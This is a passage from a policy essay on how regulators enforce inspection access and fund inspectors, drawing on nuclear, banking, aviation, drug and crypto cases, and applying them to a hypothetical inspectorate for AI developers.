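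The NRC does not appear to have ever revoked a commercial power reactor's operating license because of something the owner did wrong. Its public index, *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, is not enough to prove this, because it begins in 1996 and groups revocations with orders that only modify or suspend a license.

Under the U.S. Code, the NRC can take possession of a reactor whose owner has lost the license and have it operated for as long as "public convenience and necessity" require, if it compensates the owner. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, it can take over a plant before completing the usual procedures. This should make the threat of revocation more credible, since the plant could keep producing electricity. But the NRC would need people who could run that particular reactor, and most of them would already work for the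 owner.

After the BCCI scandal, Congress tried to force bank regulators to at least consider revocation by passing the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992. If a national bank is guilty of an offense under either of two money-laundering statutes, the Comptroller of the Currency must notify it that he intends to terminate its charter and must schedule a hearing. He can still decide not to terminate the charter. He must consider whether senior executives knew about the crime, whether the bank cooperated and improved its controls, and whether the local community would be left without adequate banking services. That last factor could favor a large bank with many branches.

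American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* reported shortly before TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 that regulators had not used this power in 32 years. HSBC let more than $881 million in drug cartel money pass through but avoided a conviction in 2012 with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a firm need not plead guilty if it meets certain conditions. Riggs National Bank pleaded guilty to a different offense in 2005, after another bank had agreed to buy it. Daniel Stipano, who worked at the OCC for 30 years, told American Banker that a charter hearing for a significant bank could harm the broader financial system.

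TD Bank came closer than the others. It was the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the Department of Justice. But only its holding company pleaded guilty to completed offenses, which were failing to maintain proper controls and failing to file accurate reports.

In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, Chopra explained why such details matter. Conspiracy is a separate crime that the 1992 Act does not list, and the Act's penalties do not cover holding companies. He thought prosecutors and banks had designed some plea agreements to get around the Act. In a discussion draft, *FDIC Enforcement Policy*, he proposed that the FDIC begin proceedings to end deposit insurance after any conviction related to money laundering, whatever the formal charge.

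Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Justice Department of "legal gymnastics" that let TD escape the bank death penalty (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). The department replied that it had consulted the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and that its prosecutors must consider the harm a case could do to employees, shareholders and the public. It did not say whether it had chosen the charges to avoid a charter hearing.

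Congress made the hearing compulsory after a conviction, but prosecutors still control whether there is one. Fear of the consequences affects their decision before the case reaches the Comptroller.

### Closing a reactor for two years

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later, the NRC ordered the owner to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already down for refueling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), staff had slept or been inattentive on various shifts for at least five months, and managers either knew or should have known.

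The owner, Philadelphia Electric, kept its license but could not operate the plant. It had to give the NRC a detailed plan for complying with the agency's requirements before it could ask to restart either reactor. Two years later, the Commission voted 3–0 to lift the order. The closure had cost the company about $250 million in plant changes, replacement electricity and its share of a fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

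The fine was $1.25 million, the largest since Congress gave the NRC the power to impose civil penalties in 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The closure cost about 200 times as much, so the NRC did not need to threaten revocation to make an owner take it seriously.

The threat of a temporary closure can also lose credibility. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of Davis-Besse in Ohio and similar plants to inspect certain tubes for cracks by December 31, or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, Davis-Besse's owner, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, but then agreed to a mid-February shutdown, roughly halfway between the two dates.

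Soon after the reactor closed, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. A lining less than a third of an inch thick was left to hold back the cooling water.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, found that the NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant. The agency had instead used guidance for changing a license, and had not always followed it. The NRC's risk estimate was too low, but it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

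The NRC's inspector general went further and concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy, according to the trade magazine ENR. The NRC (2003) called that report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and said the order had become unnecessary. The draft order may still have had some effect, since FirstEnergy gave up about six weeks of operation. But the NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance for shutdown decisions. Without such guidance, an owner has more room to bargain over the date, and outsiders have no standard for judging the result.

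The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* argues that the NRC has also been inconsistent about sleeping staff, contrasting the 1987 order with a much milder response in 2007. The 2007 case at Peach Bottom involved security guards, so a lighter penalty may have been justified. But a manager trying to estimate q would learn little from the two cases.

### Limits on growth

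A regulator can also let a firm keep operating but stop it from growing. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion because of its fake-accounts scandal, according to Banking Dive. The cap deprived shareholders of the profits from further growth without taking the bank away from existing customers.

The Federal Reserve lifted its cap on Wells Fargo's growth in June 2025, after the bank improved its governance and risk management and completed an outside review (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the bank's managers, its board and "strict supervision" (quoted in RegReport, *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025).

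Barr had been in charge of that supervision until a few months earlier, so he was not a neutral judge. The seven years the bank needed are also hard to interpret. Its problems may have been very large, or the cap may have been tolerable enough that managers did not hurry.

The OCC's October 2024 order against TD allows the agency to impose tighter restrictions the longer TD's two US banks take to comply. The order limited the banks' combined assets to their level on September 30, which TD Bank Group (2024) put at $434 billion. If the banks miss the deadlines for compliance, the OCC may require them to shrink by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year of noncompliance. The banks also need the OCC's clearance to open a branch, and their boards must justify their spending on compliance before paying dividends, according to a fact sheet from the OCC (2024).

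The FAA's limit on Boeing works similarly. After a door plug blew out in January 2024, the agency capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. It allowed 42 from October 2025 and approved an increase to 47 in May 2026, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. Boeing hopes to reach 63 eventually, AviationPros reported. It needs the money from higher output to pay down debt, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. Each planned increase gives the company another reason to satisfy the FAA.

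In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA also restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The FAA can withdraw and return that authority without changing Boeing's production certificate.

Limiting a firm's growth has little effect when the firm cannot grow anyway. Slow wing production has since delayed Boeing's attempt to settle at 47 aircraft a month, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Until Boeing fixes this, the FAA's permission to build more is worth less to the company.

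None of these sanctions punished a firm for refusing to admit inspectors. They show that regulators will impose costly penalties on important firms, but they are only indirect evidence of what would happen after a refusal.

### Does revocation stand behind the milder sanctions?

The law scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite arranged sanctions in an "enforcement pyramid" in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades the firm to fix the problem. The next levels are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties and suspension of the license, with revocation at the tip. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and moves back down when it does.

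Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency is weak if its only sanction is drastic, because it can seldom justify using it. The history of the 1992 money-laundering law fits this argument well. They also thought persuasion works better when the agency has a severe sanction in reserve, but that claim is much harder to test.

Reasonable evidence suggests that milder sanctions can work by themselves. The FDA can block drugs from a foreign plant that refuses inspection, although the plant has no American operating license to lose. Philadelphia Electric lost money every month that Peach Bottom stayed closed, and Wells Fargo could not grow until it satisfied the Federal Reserve. Both companies were already losing money or business, so a remote chance of revocation probably added little pressure.

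Smaller penalties were not enough at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. An NRC chronology lists a $200,000 fine in June 1986 over a control rod error and another fine in February 1987 over the dismissal of a worker. Company officials described radical changes only after the NRC had closed the plant. The fines concerned different faults, so this is weak evidence about what larger fines would have done, but it fits the idea that a regulator sometimes has to move up the enforcement pyramid to harsher penalties.

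The plea agreements also suggest that banks fear losing their charters more than the record justifies, since a bank certain to keep its charter would have less reason to avoid a hearing about it. However, a public hearing could frighten depositors whatever the outcome, and prosecutors had their own reasons to avoid one.

A regulator can withhold part of a firm's permission to operate only if it controls that permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* allows the agency to revoke, suspend or modify a reactor license "in whole or in part", so the power to close a plant for two years comes from the same rule as the power to close it permanently.

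This evidence suggests that regulators get firms to comply mostly through partial and temporary limits, and that complete revocation matters mainly for a firm that defies those limits. Philadelphia Electric, Wells Fargo, TD and Boeing all chose to comply, so we cannot infer from their cases how regulators would treat a large firm that ignored a shutdown order or refused to pay its fines.

### Notice, hearings and delay

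The Constitution requires due process, meaning a fair procedure, before the government revokes a firm's license. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give the firm written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it before starting to revoke the license. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A deliberate refusal to admit inspectors would probably count as willful.

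Anyone whose interests a reactor license case may affect, which can include neighbors as well as the owner, can ask the NRC for a hearing. When a bank's directors have knowingly broken the national banking laws, the Comptroller has to sue to revoke the bank's charter, and a federal court must first find the violation. In a money-laundering case, the Comptroller's office holds the hearing itself, and the bank can then challenge the decision in court.

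Orders that stop short of taking away a bank's license are faster. According to the statute as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a contested cease-and-desist order against a bank takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it and stays in force unless the agency or a court suspends it or sets it aside. If the bank consents, the order can take effect at once. Banking agencies can also issue a temporary order, effective immediately, when a bank's records are too incomplete or inaccurate for them to determine its condition, which could be useful if the bank is hiding something.

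In aviation, a manufacturer can appeal the FAA's order to the National Transportation Safety Board, and the appeal normally puts the order on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately and the board must decide the appeal within 60 days.

Delay can change the result of the invented example. If an appeal stopped the $1 million daily fine from running for the first 60 of the 90 days, the expected cost of refusing would fall from $81 million to $27 million, so the firm would again save money by hiding the $50 million fault. It might also use those 60 days to repair the fault or destroy the evidence.

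When an order takes effect immediately, delay hurts the firm instead. The NRC closed Peach Bottom a week after the tip, and the owner had to pay for replacement electricity until it persuaded the agency to let it restart. This gives the regulator a lot of power, and a mistaken order could cost a firm money it would never recover. Agencies therefore need a good reason to act before a hearing, and a firm's refusal to let inspectors in on one afternoon would be hard to describe as an emergency.

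A licensing statute could make refusing access sufficient grounds for a short, partial suspension, with a hearing within days. The firm could quickly challenge a mistaken suspension, but it could not keep inspectors out for months without penalty while it appealed.

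## Who pays for the inspectors?

Penalties for turning inspectors away matter only if the regulator can afford to send them. The FAA pays its inspectors mostly from money Congress votes each year, while the NRC bills nuclear plants for its inspectors' time. The OCC charges each bank according to its size, and the FDA charges drug makers on terms it negotiates with the industry.

### What a reactor owner pays

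The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget from applicants and license holders, apart from certain activities that taxpayers fund. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the agency's budget at $971.5 million, of which it must recover about $818.8 million. The NRC expects to collect $188.2 million of this through hourly charges for work on a particular plant or application, under Part 170 of its regulations, and the rest through annual fees under Part 171.

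The annual fee for each of the 95 operating reactors is $5,554,000, plus $325,000 for oversight of spent fuel and closed plants. Congress required that, as far as practicable, the main fee not exceed its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. That cap is now $6,537,000.

The owner also pays by the hour for its resident inspectors. Under the eCFR's *Payment of fees*, the NRC bills the plant every quarter for all the time a resident inspector is on duty, except time spent helping at another site. Utilities challenged inspection fees in court, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that the agency could charge for routine inspections, according to a later NRC account. The NRC's *Byproduct material; medical use*, its fee rule for fiscal 1998, began charging plants the full cost of resident inspectors, at $124 an hour for reactor work. The rate is now $337, while consumer prices have only roughly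 doubled since then.

To calculate the rate, the NRC first estimates its chargeable hours. For fiscal 2026 it expected the equivalent of 1,582.1 full-time employees to work directly on its programs, for 1,481 hours each after leave, training and administration:

1,582.1 × 1,481 = 2,343,090 hours

It then divides its costs by those hours.

| Cost | Budget | Per chargeable hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of staff doing the work | $361.3 million | $154 |
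| Program support | $115.3 million | $49 |
| Agency support, such as offices and computing | $312.3 million | $133 |
| **Total** | **$788.9 million** | **$337** |

More than half of the rate is overhead. The rate rises when the agency loses staff, because the same overhead is spread over fewer people. Staff losses were the main reason it rose from $318 the year before.

The 2026 cut in inspection hours may therefore save owners less than they expect. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, and the owner pays for their time on duty whether or not they are inspecting. If hourly billing falls and the NRC's budget does not, the annual fee has to rise. In fiscal 2026 the agency expected $15.5 million less in hourly fees from power reactors, mostly for reasons unrelated to inspection. This drop contributed to a $235,000 increase in the annual fee per reactor.

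The ADVANCE Act of 2024 created a lower rate, now $154 an hour, for certain Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work on advanced reactor applications. The rate covers only the pay and benefits of the reactor safety staff who do the work, so taxpayers pay the overhead. The NRC has also capped the total fee for some reviews, following Executive Order 14300. Neither change lowers the hourly charge for a resident inspector at an existing plant.

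### Banks, drugs and aircraft

The OCC does not depend on annual appropriations. Twice a year it charges each bank under a schedule based on total assets, which the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) sets out for 2026. A bank with $10 billion in assets pays a fixed amount for the first $6 billion and a small percentage of the other $4 billion:

$226,287 + (0.000029929 × $4,000,000,000) = $346,003

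A bank with $10 billion in assets pays about $692,000 a year, or 7 cents for every $1,000 of assets. A bank with $100 million pays $17,692, or about 18 cents per $1,000. Banks rated 3 pay a 50% surcharge, and those rated 4 or 5 pay double, because troubled banks take more work to supervise. The $10 billion bank would owe almost $1.4 million a year if its rating fell to 4.

In December 2026 the OCC announced a 25% cut in its 2027 rates, which would reduce the same bank's ordinary bill to about $519,000. The agency gave its growing surplus as one reason, according to the release reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *OCC Reduces Assessment Rates For National Banks And Federal Savings Associations* (2026).

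Most of the FDA's drug fees pay for reviewing products, although a review can include inspecting the plant. For fiscal 2027, an application that requires clinical data costs $4,600,753, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Companies also pay an annual program fee for certain approved products. Congress has to renew the fee law every five years. The current term ends in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

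Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance targets with the industry. One is to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. The targets give companies something useful for their money and let the public check whether the FDA was on time. But the best-known targets concern speed, and a company that wants a quick approval has much less reason to bargain for longer inspections. The separate program for generic drugs, which dates from 2012, comes closer to charging for inspections. Plants pay a fee every year, and foreign plants pay more because inspecting them costs more.

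Congress funds the FAA's routine inspections of Boeing's factories, and the FAA does not bill Boeing for them. Most of the money comes from a trust fund that collects aviation taxes, including a 7.5% tax on domestic tickets, so airline passengers pay for much of the work.

### Ten evaluators at an AI developer

Suppose a regulator stationed ten evaluators at an AI developer and charged for 1,500 hours of each one's time at the NRC's rate:

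10 × 1,500 × $337 = $5,055,000 a year

This sum is less than the annual fee for one reactor. It is only a rough estimate, because it uses a different agency's overhead and leaves out contractors and any computing power the evaluators would need for tests. The OCC's hourly fee for special examinations will be $131 in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC to Cut Bank Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026). At that rate, the same 15,000 hours would cost $1,965,000.

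The sum also depends on AI specialists accepting what the NRC pays. The NRC budgets an average of about $228,000 in pay and benefits for each employee doing direct program work, and leading AI developers often pay experienced researchers several times that. If each evaluator cost $600,000 and the NRC's overhead stayed the same, the total would be about $8.7 million.

An agency also needs legal permission to pay that much. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, stops a little below $200,000 a year. Several inspecting agencies have at least some freedom from it:

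- The OCC and the FDIC have set their own pay scales since a 1989 law, which also tells the banking agencies to keep their pay comparable with one another.
- The FAA has had its own pay system since 1996.
- A 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientific and technical staff as much as the President's salary of $400,000.
- The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC more freedom to hire and pay a limited number of specialists.

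A new AI inspectorate that paid ordinary government salaries would struggle to hire people who understand how developers train their models, even if the developers covered all its costs.

### Do fees protect inspectors from budget fights?

Supporters of fees argue that a firm that runs a dangerous business should pay for the inspections it makes necessary, and that the inspectorate can then grow with the industry without competing against schools or the army for tax money. They also expect fees to keep inspectors at work when politicians disagree about the budget.

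A lapse in government funding can disrupt inspections. During the 35-day government shutdown that ended in January 2019, the FAA initially sent many of its safety inspectors home, then recalled large numbers of them to work without pay.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its money from fees, but this did not protect it from a government shutdown or staff losses. Congress must still appropriate its budget before it can spend the money, and a shutdown reduced the hourly billings it expected for fiscal 2026. The NRC also expected to have about 121 fewer employees in direct program work that year, even though fees would have covered most of their salaries. It attributed the drop mainly to voluntary resignations, including those under the Deferred Resignation Program, the Trump administration's offer of paid leave to federal employees who agreed to quit.

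The OCC can keep working through a government shutdown because it spends the assessments it collects from banks without waiting for Congress. Comptroller Gould still limited examiners' days at banks, and the FDIC, which is funded by insurance premiums, set out to cut a fifth of its staff. Fees can protect inspectors from a deadlock in Congress if the agency may spend them without an annual vote, but they offer little protection against an agency head or a President who wants less inspection.

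The Supreme Court considered whether an agency may operate without annual appropriations in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). The Constitution forbids spending public money without an appropriation made by law. The bureau draws the amount its director requests, up to a cap, from the Federal Reserve's earnings, and payday lenders argued that this arrangement was not an appropriation. The Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two, holding that a law is an appropriation if it authorizes spending from an identified source of public money for designated purposes. It noted that early Congresses let customs officers and the Post Office be funded partly from what they collected.

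The bureau does not charge the firms it examines, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a law that let an inspectorate collect and spend license fees. Congress can still change the funding, as it did in 2025 when it lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5% of a fixed measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses.

### Washington Mutual's $30 million

The main objection to fees is that an agency may go easy on a firm whose money it needs. From 2003 to 2008, Washington Mutual paid its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), at least $30 million a year, or 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. OTS oversaw about 765 institutions in 2009, so Washington Mutual's share was roughly 100 times what it would have been if all institutions had paid equally.

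OTS examiners found many problems at the bank, but the agency took no enforcement action over the bank's safety and soundness until 2008. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized regulators for treating banks as "constituents". *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* (InvestmentNews, April 2010) reported the panel's view that OTS had been too close to the bank's executives.

This fits the objection, but it does not prove that the fees caused the leniency. The FDIC would have collected Washington Mutual's insurance premiums whichever agency supervised the bank, yet it agreed with OTS's favorable rating until 2008.

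A regulator may also be able to rely safely on one firm for a large share of its revenue if the firm cannot switch to another regulator. Constellation, the biggest American nuclear operator, runs 21 of the country's 95 reactors, and those 21 account for about 22% of the annual reactor fees. That is a larger share than Washington Mutual's. But no other agency can license Constellation's plants, and the company cannot reduce the NRC's income by complaining about an inspector.

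A bank has more choice of supervisor because it can apply to exchange a federal charter for a state one, or the reverse. Its old supervisor then loses the bank's assessments. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, converted its national bank into a federal savings bank, which moved its supervision from the OCC to the OTS. The Dodd-Frank Act later made it harder for a bank to switch while it is under a serious enforcement order.

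The best evidence on differences between bank supervisors comes from state-chartered banks, which federal and state examiners often take turns inspecting. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares the ratings that both gave to the same banks and finds that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. It links the gap to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to the agencies' resources, and finds no support for the theory that state regulators were serving their own interests. A bank that switches regulators may well find a more lenient examiner, though not necessarily because of the examiner's budget.

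Supervisors compete for banks on price. The OCC said its 2027 fee cut would help encourage new entrants to the federal system, Newsroom America reported. The surcharge for poor ratings lets the OCC earn more, at least at first, by giving a bank a bad rating, but it also gives the bank another reason to leave.

Fee dependence could be worse in AI because there are few frontier developers. If five of them funded an inspectorate, each would supply a fifth of its money on average. The NRC's method offers some protection. The agency calculates the total it must collect from reactors as a group and divides it among them, so if one firm shut down, the others would make up the loss. An AI law could use the same method, provided no second agency could offer a cheaper license.

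### When the firm hires its own assessor

A firm that hires a private assessor can usually choose the assessor, negotiate the price, and hire someone else the next year if it dislikes the report, none of which it can do when it pays a compulsory fee to an agency. This difference matters for the independent verification organizations in recent AI bills, because their income could come from the developers they assess.

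The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits and let each plant choose and pay its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Those plants could not choose their auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent staff went back to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

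Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants polluted less in response.

The auditors were private in both groups, so private assessors can report honestly under the right rules. But Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

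Bond ratings, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, give clearer evidence of how the source of payment affects findings. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while it still charged investors. The gap disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974. This was not a randomized experiment, and lower ratings are not always more accurate, but the result suggests that payment by the firm can affect findings even without outright corruption.

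A law that relied on private AI assessors could still make developers pay for the assessments. The regulator could collect the money, assign the assessors and repeat some of their tests, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

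## How have governments put an industry already in operation under license?

A new inspectorate funded by license fees has no licensees to charge on its first day. If the industry is already operating, the inspectorate also has hundreds of firms to assess, few staff, and no settled standards. The firms have invested under the old rules, and their customers depend on them. A law that closed every unlicensed firm at once would deprive people of their bank or airline before anyone had found fault with it.

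The US federal government mostly avoided having to license a nuclear power industry that was already operating. Federal law kept reactors in government hands until 1954, when the Atomic Energy Act let private companies own them under license. No company had a power reactor yet, so none could lose one by being refused a license. General Electric got the first power reactor license in 1957, for a small plant at Vallecitos, California, and later owners knew when they built their plants that they would be inspected.

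Most industries operate long before legislatures license them. When a license requirement begins, legislatures often grandfather existing firms, letting them continue temporarily or permanently.

### Taxing banks into the national system

When the Civil War began, American paper money consisted almost entirely of notes issued by banks with state charters. Congress created national bank charters in February 1863 and invited state banks to convert, which would bring them under federal examiners. Many hesitated because, according to the OCC, bankers disliked the capital requirements, the limits on real estate lending and the prospect of tougher federal oversight. Some also did not want to give up a name like the Planters and Drovers Bank to become the "Second National".

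In March 1865 Congress put a 10% tax on state bank notes that any bank paid out after July 1, 1866, a date it later moved to August 1. The tax made issuing these notes unprofitable, though Congress had not banned them or closed the state banks. A state bank that lent $100,000 in its own notes for a year at 7% would earn $7,000 in interest and owe $10,000 in tax.

Banks took national charters before the tax took effect. By the end of 1865 there were 1,582 national banks, according to *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*. The OCC counts 1,600 state banks in 1860 and 300 in 1866.

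According to Jaremski (2013), in *State Banks and the National Banking Acts*, the new laws caused 934 state banks to convert to national charters and 263 to close between 1863 and 1870. He finds that the capital requirements kept many banks from converting, while the note tax caused most of the closures. Small rural banks could have too little capital to join the national system and be unable to survive outside it. He finds that farming areas lost banks as a result, while industrial areas gained them.

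The Veazie Bank of Maine paid the tax under protest and sued, arguing that Congress was trying to destroy a business that the state had authorized. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869). The majority thought that voters, not judges, should deal with an oppressive tax. It also reasoned that Congress, having created a national currency, could restrict notes that competed with it. Justice Samuel Nelson, dissenting, put the bank's total federal taxes at about 16% a year and warned that such taxes could destroy the states' power to charter banks.

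State banking survived because banks came to rely less on issuing notes. They could also lend by adding money to a customer's account, and the 10% tax did not apply to deposits. *The Dawn of an 'Age of Deposits' in the United States* (Jaremski and Rousseau, 2015) found that individuals' deposits grew from 4% of national output in 1863–64 to 23% by the time Congress founded the Federal Reserve. State rules were also looser than federal ones. The number of national banks rose only from 3,484 to 3,731 in the 1890s, while state banks kept multiplying, according to *The Political Economy of Banking Regulation* (White, 1982). The tax had brought many banks under federal examination, but later ones could still choose a state charter.

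### Nearly eight thousand examinations in three months

In June 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, Congress offered deposit insurance to state banks that would accept a federal examination. The temporary fund opened on January 1, 1934, and covered up to $2,500 for each depositor. Licensed members of the Federal Reserve System joined automatically. Other banks needed their state to certify that they were solvent, and then the FDIC had to examine and approve them.

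More than 7,800 of these other banks applied, about 85% of those in the country. The FDIC set up its examination division on October 1, borrowed examiners from the Comptroller and the states, and hired former bankers. The *Annual Report of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1935) records a peak of 1,676 examiners on December 8 and 7,785 completed examinations by the end of the month. The FDIC did not charge banks for examinations, and it could start work before it had any income from banks because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks had supplied its capital.

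Examiners found about 1,000 applicant banks insolvent. A special department helped them raise money locally, get guarantees from their directors or sell stock to a federal lending agency, and only about 140 failed to get insurance. In one Midwestern state, more than 100 banks had possible liabilities that threatened their solvency. The FDIC insured them under a conditional contract that specified how they had to remove the threat.

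The FDIC admitted many weak banks and then re-examined them. At the admission examinations, 744 banks had no sound capital left after examiners deducted their bad assets. By the latest round of examinations, in 1934 and early 1935, the number had fallen to 45. A recovering economy and government investment contributed to the drop, so the figures do not measure the examiners' own effect.

The offer of insurance worked much less well with mutual savings banks, which their depositors own. Only 36% joined, and 169 of the 214 members left in mid-1934, according to the FDIC. These banks could legally restrict withdrawals, so they had less to fear from a run and less reason to accept FDIC examination in exchange for insurance.

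### Airlines and medical devices

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 required airlines to hold a certificate of public convenience and necessity for the routes they flew. An airline that had flown its routes continuously from May 14 to August 22, 1938, was entitled to a certificate for them unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. Unlike a newcomer, it did not have to prove that the public needed the routes.

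The Act gave existing airlines an easy route to a license. It separately gave the new aviation authority access "at all times" to every air carrier's land, buildings, equipment and records, even if the carrier was still waiting for its certificate.

Congress took a different approach to medical devices because it had to deal with products already in use as well as the firms that made them. Under the Medical Device Amendments of May 28, 1976, the riskiest new devices needed FDA approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. Equally risky devices already on the market could stay there until the FDA issued a rule requiring that evidence.

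A new device could also avoid full approval if the FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to one sold before the 1976 law. Without this rule, makers of old devices would have had a monopoly on anything similar. But the rule also extended the exemption to products that nobody had invented when the law passed.

Before the amendments, FDA officers could inspect device plants, but there was a gap in the review of products. The amendments required the plants to register and extended the FDA's access to some of their records.

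### Europe's deadline for crypto firms

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) began requiring licenses for crypto exchanges and similar businesses on December 30, 2024. Under Article 143(3), countries could let firms already operating lawfully continue under national rules until July 1, 2026. That permission ended earlier if the regulator granted or refused the firm's license, according to Mondaq's *MiCA's Transition Ends on 1 July 2026*. A firm whose application was still pending at the deadline had no right to continue operating.

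Countries could also choose a shorter transition. Germany's ended on December 31, 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *They are not kidding*, while Luxembourg used the full 18 months.

By late June 2026, only about 210 of more than 1,200 registered firms had converted to a MiCA license, and ten EU jurisdictions had issued none, according to figures from the crypto data company Kaiko cited in *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers* (Lambert, 2026). The figures probably overstate how many businesses the law forced out, because a MiCA license covers the whole European market and a group that had registered in several countries needs only one. Still, a sound firm could lose its right to operate because its regulator was slow.

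The EU's securities markets authority, ESMA (2026), warned a week before the deadline that even significant firms might miss it. Firms without a license had to stop taking new EU clients immediately and limit their services to helping existing clients sell or move their assets. They also had to announce a date on which they would close any remaining positions automatically.

Closing a crypto firm usually does less harm than closing a reactor, because customers can move their assets to a licensed exchange.

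### Five kinds of transition

These cases suggest five ways to treat existing firms, and a law can combine them. The 1934 scheme, for example, relied on inducement and used conditional contracts as provisional licenses.

| Transition rule | Example | When inspectors get in | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline with closure** | EU crypto firms, 2026 | Full supervision after licensing; national rules until then | Customers suddenly lose a service |
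| **Provisional license** | Banks insured under conditional contracts, 1934 | Before the license, and again while it lasts | Temporary permission becomes permanent |
| **License by right** | Airlines, 1938 | First day, because the Act covered every carrier | Existing firms keep a privileged position |
| **Inducement** | National bank charters, 1863; deposit insurance, 1934 | When the firm converts or applies | Firms that do not want the benefit stay out |
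| **Threshold for new activity** | Medical devices, 1976 | First day for factories, but old products escape full review | The exemption spreads to new products |

A legislature can require every existing firm to register and admit inspectors immediately, as a condition of temporary permission to operate until the regulator decides on its license. The regulator can then write its standards and review applications while its inspectors are already inside the firms. If access comes only with the full license, the regulator has to judge applicants largely on what they choose to submit, and a firm with something to hide has a reason to apply as late as possible.

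Temporary permission needs an end date, but governments can postpone it. Congress postponed the permanent deposit insurance plan from July 1934 to July 1935, partly because weak banks could not have raised enough capital in time. The EU kept to its final date, although some of its regulators had issued no licenses.

Legislators also have to decide what happens to a firm whose application is late through no fault of its own. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a license holder that applies for renewal on time can generally keep operating until the agency decides. A firm that has never held a license does not get that protection unless the new statute provides it.

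### Does grandfathering protect incumbents and weaken standards?

Airlines are the usual evidence that grandfathering protects incumbents. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which issued airline certificates, received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter scheduled service on the main domestic routes. It granted none, according to a Senate subcommittee's 1975 report. Airlines that flew only within California did not need the Board's certificate, and they charged roughly half as much for similar distances.

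But the certificates of 1938 were only part of the reason for this. They gave existing airlines a head start, which would have mattered much less if the Board had not then spent decades refusing to admit qualified newcomers. The case also provides little evidence about safety, because the route certificates were separate from the rules on safe operation.

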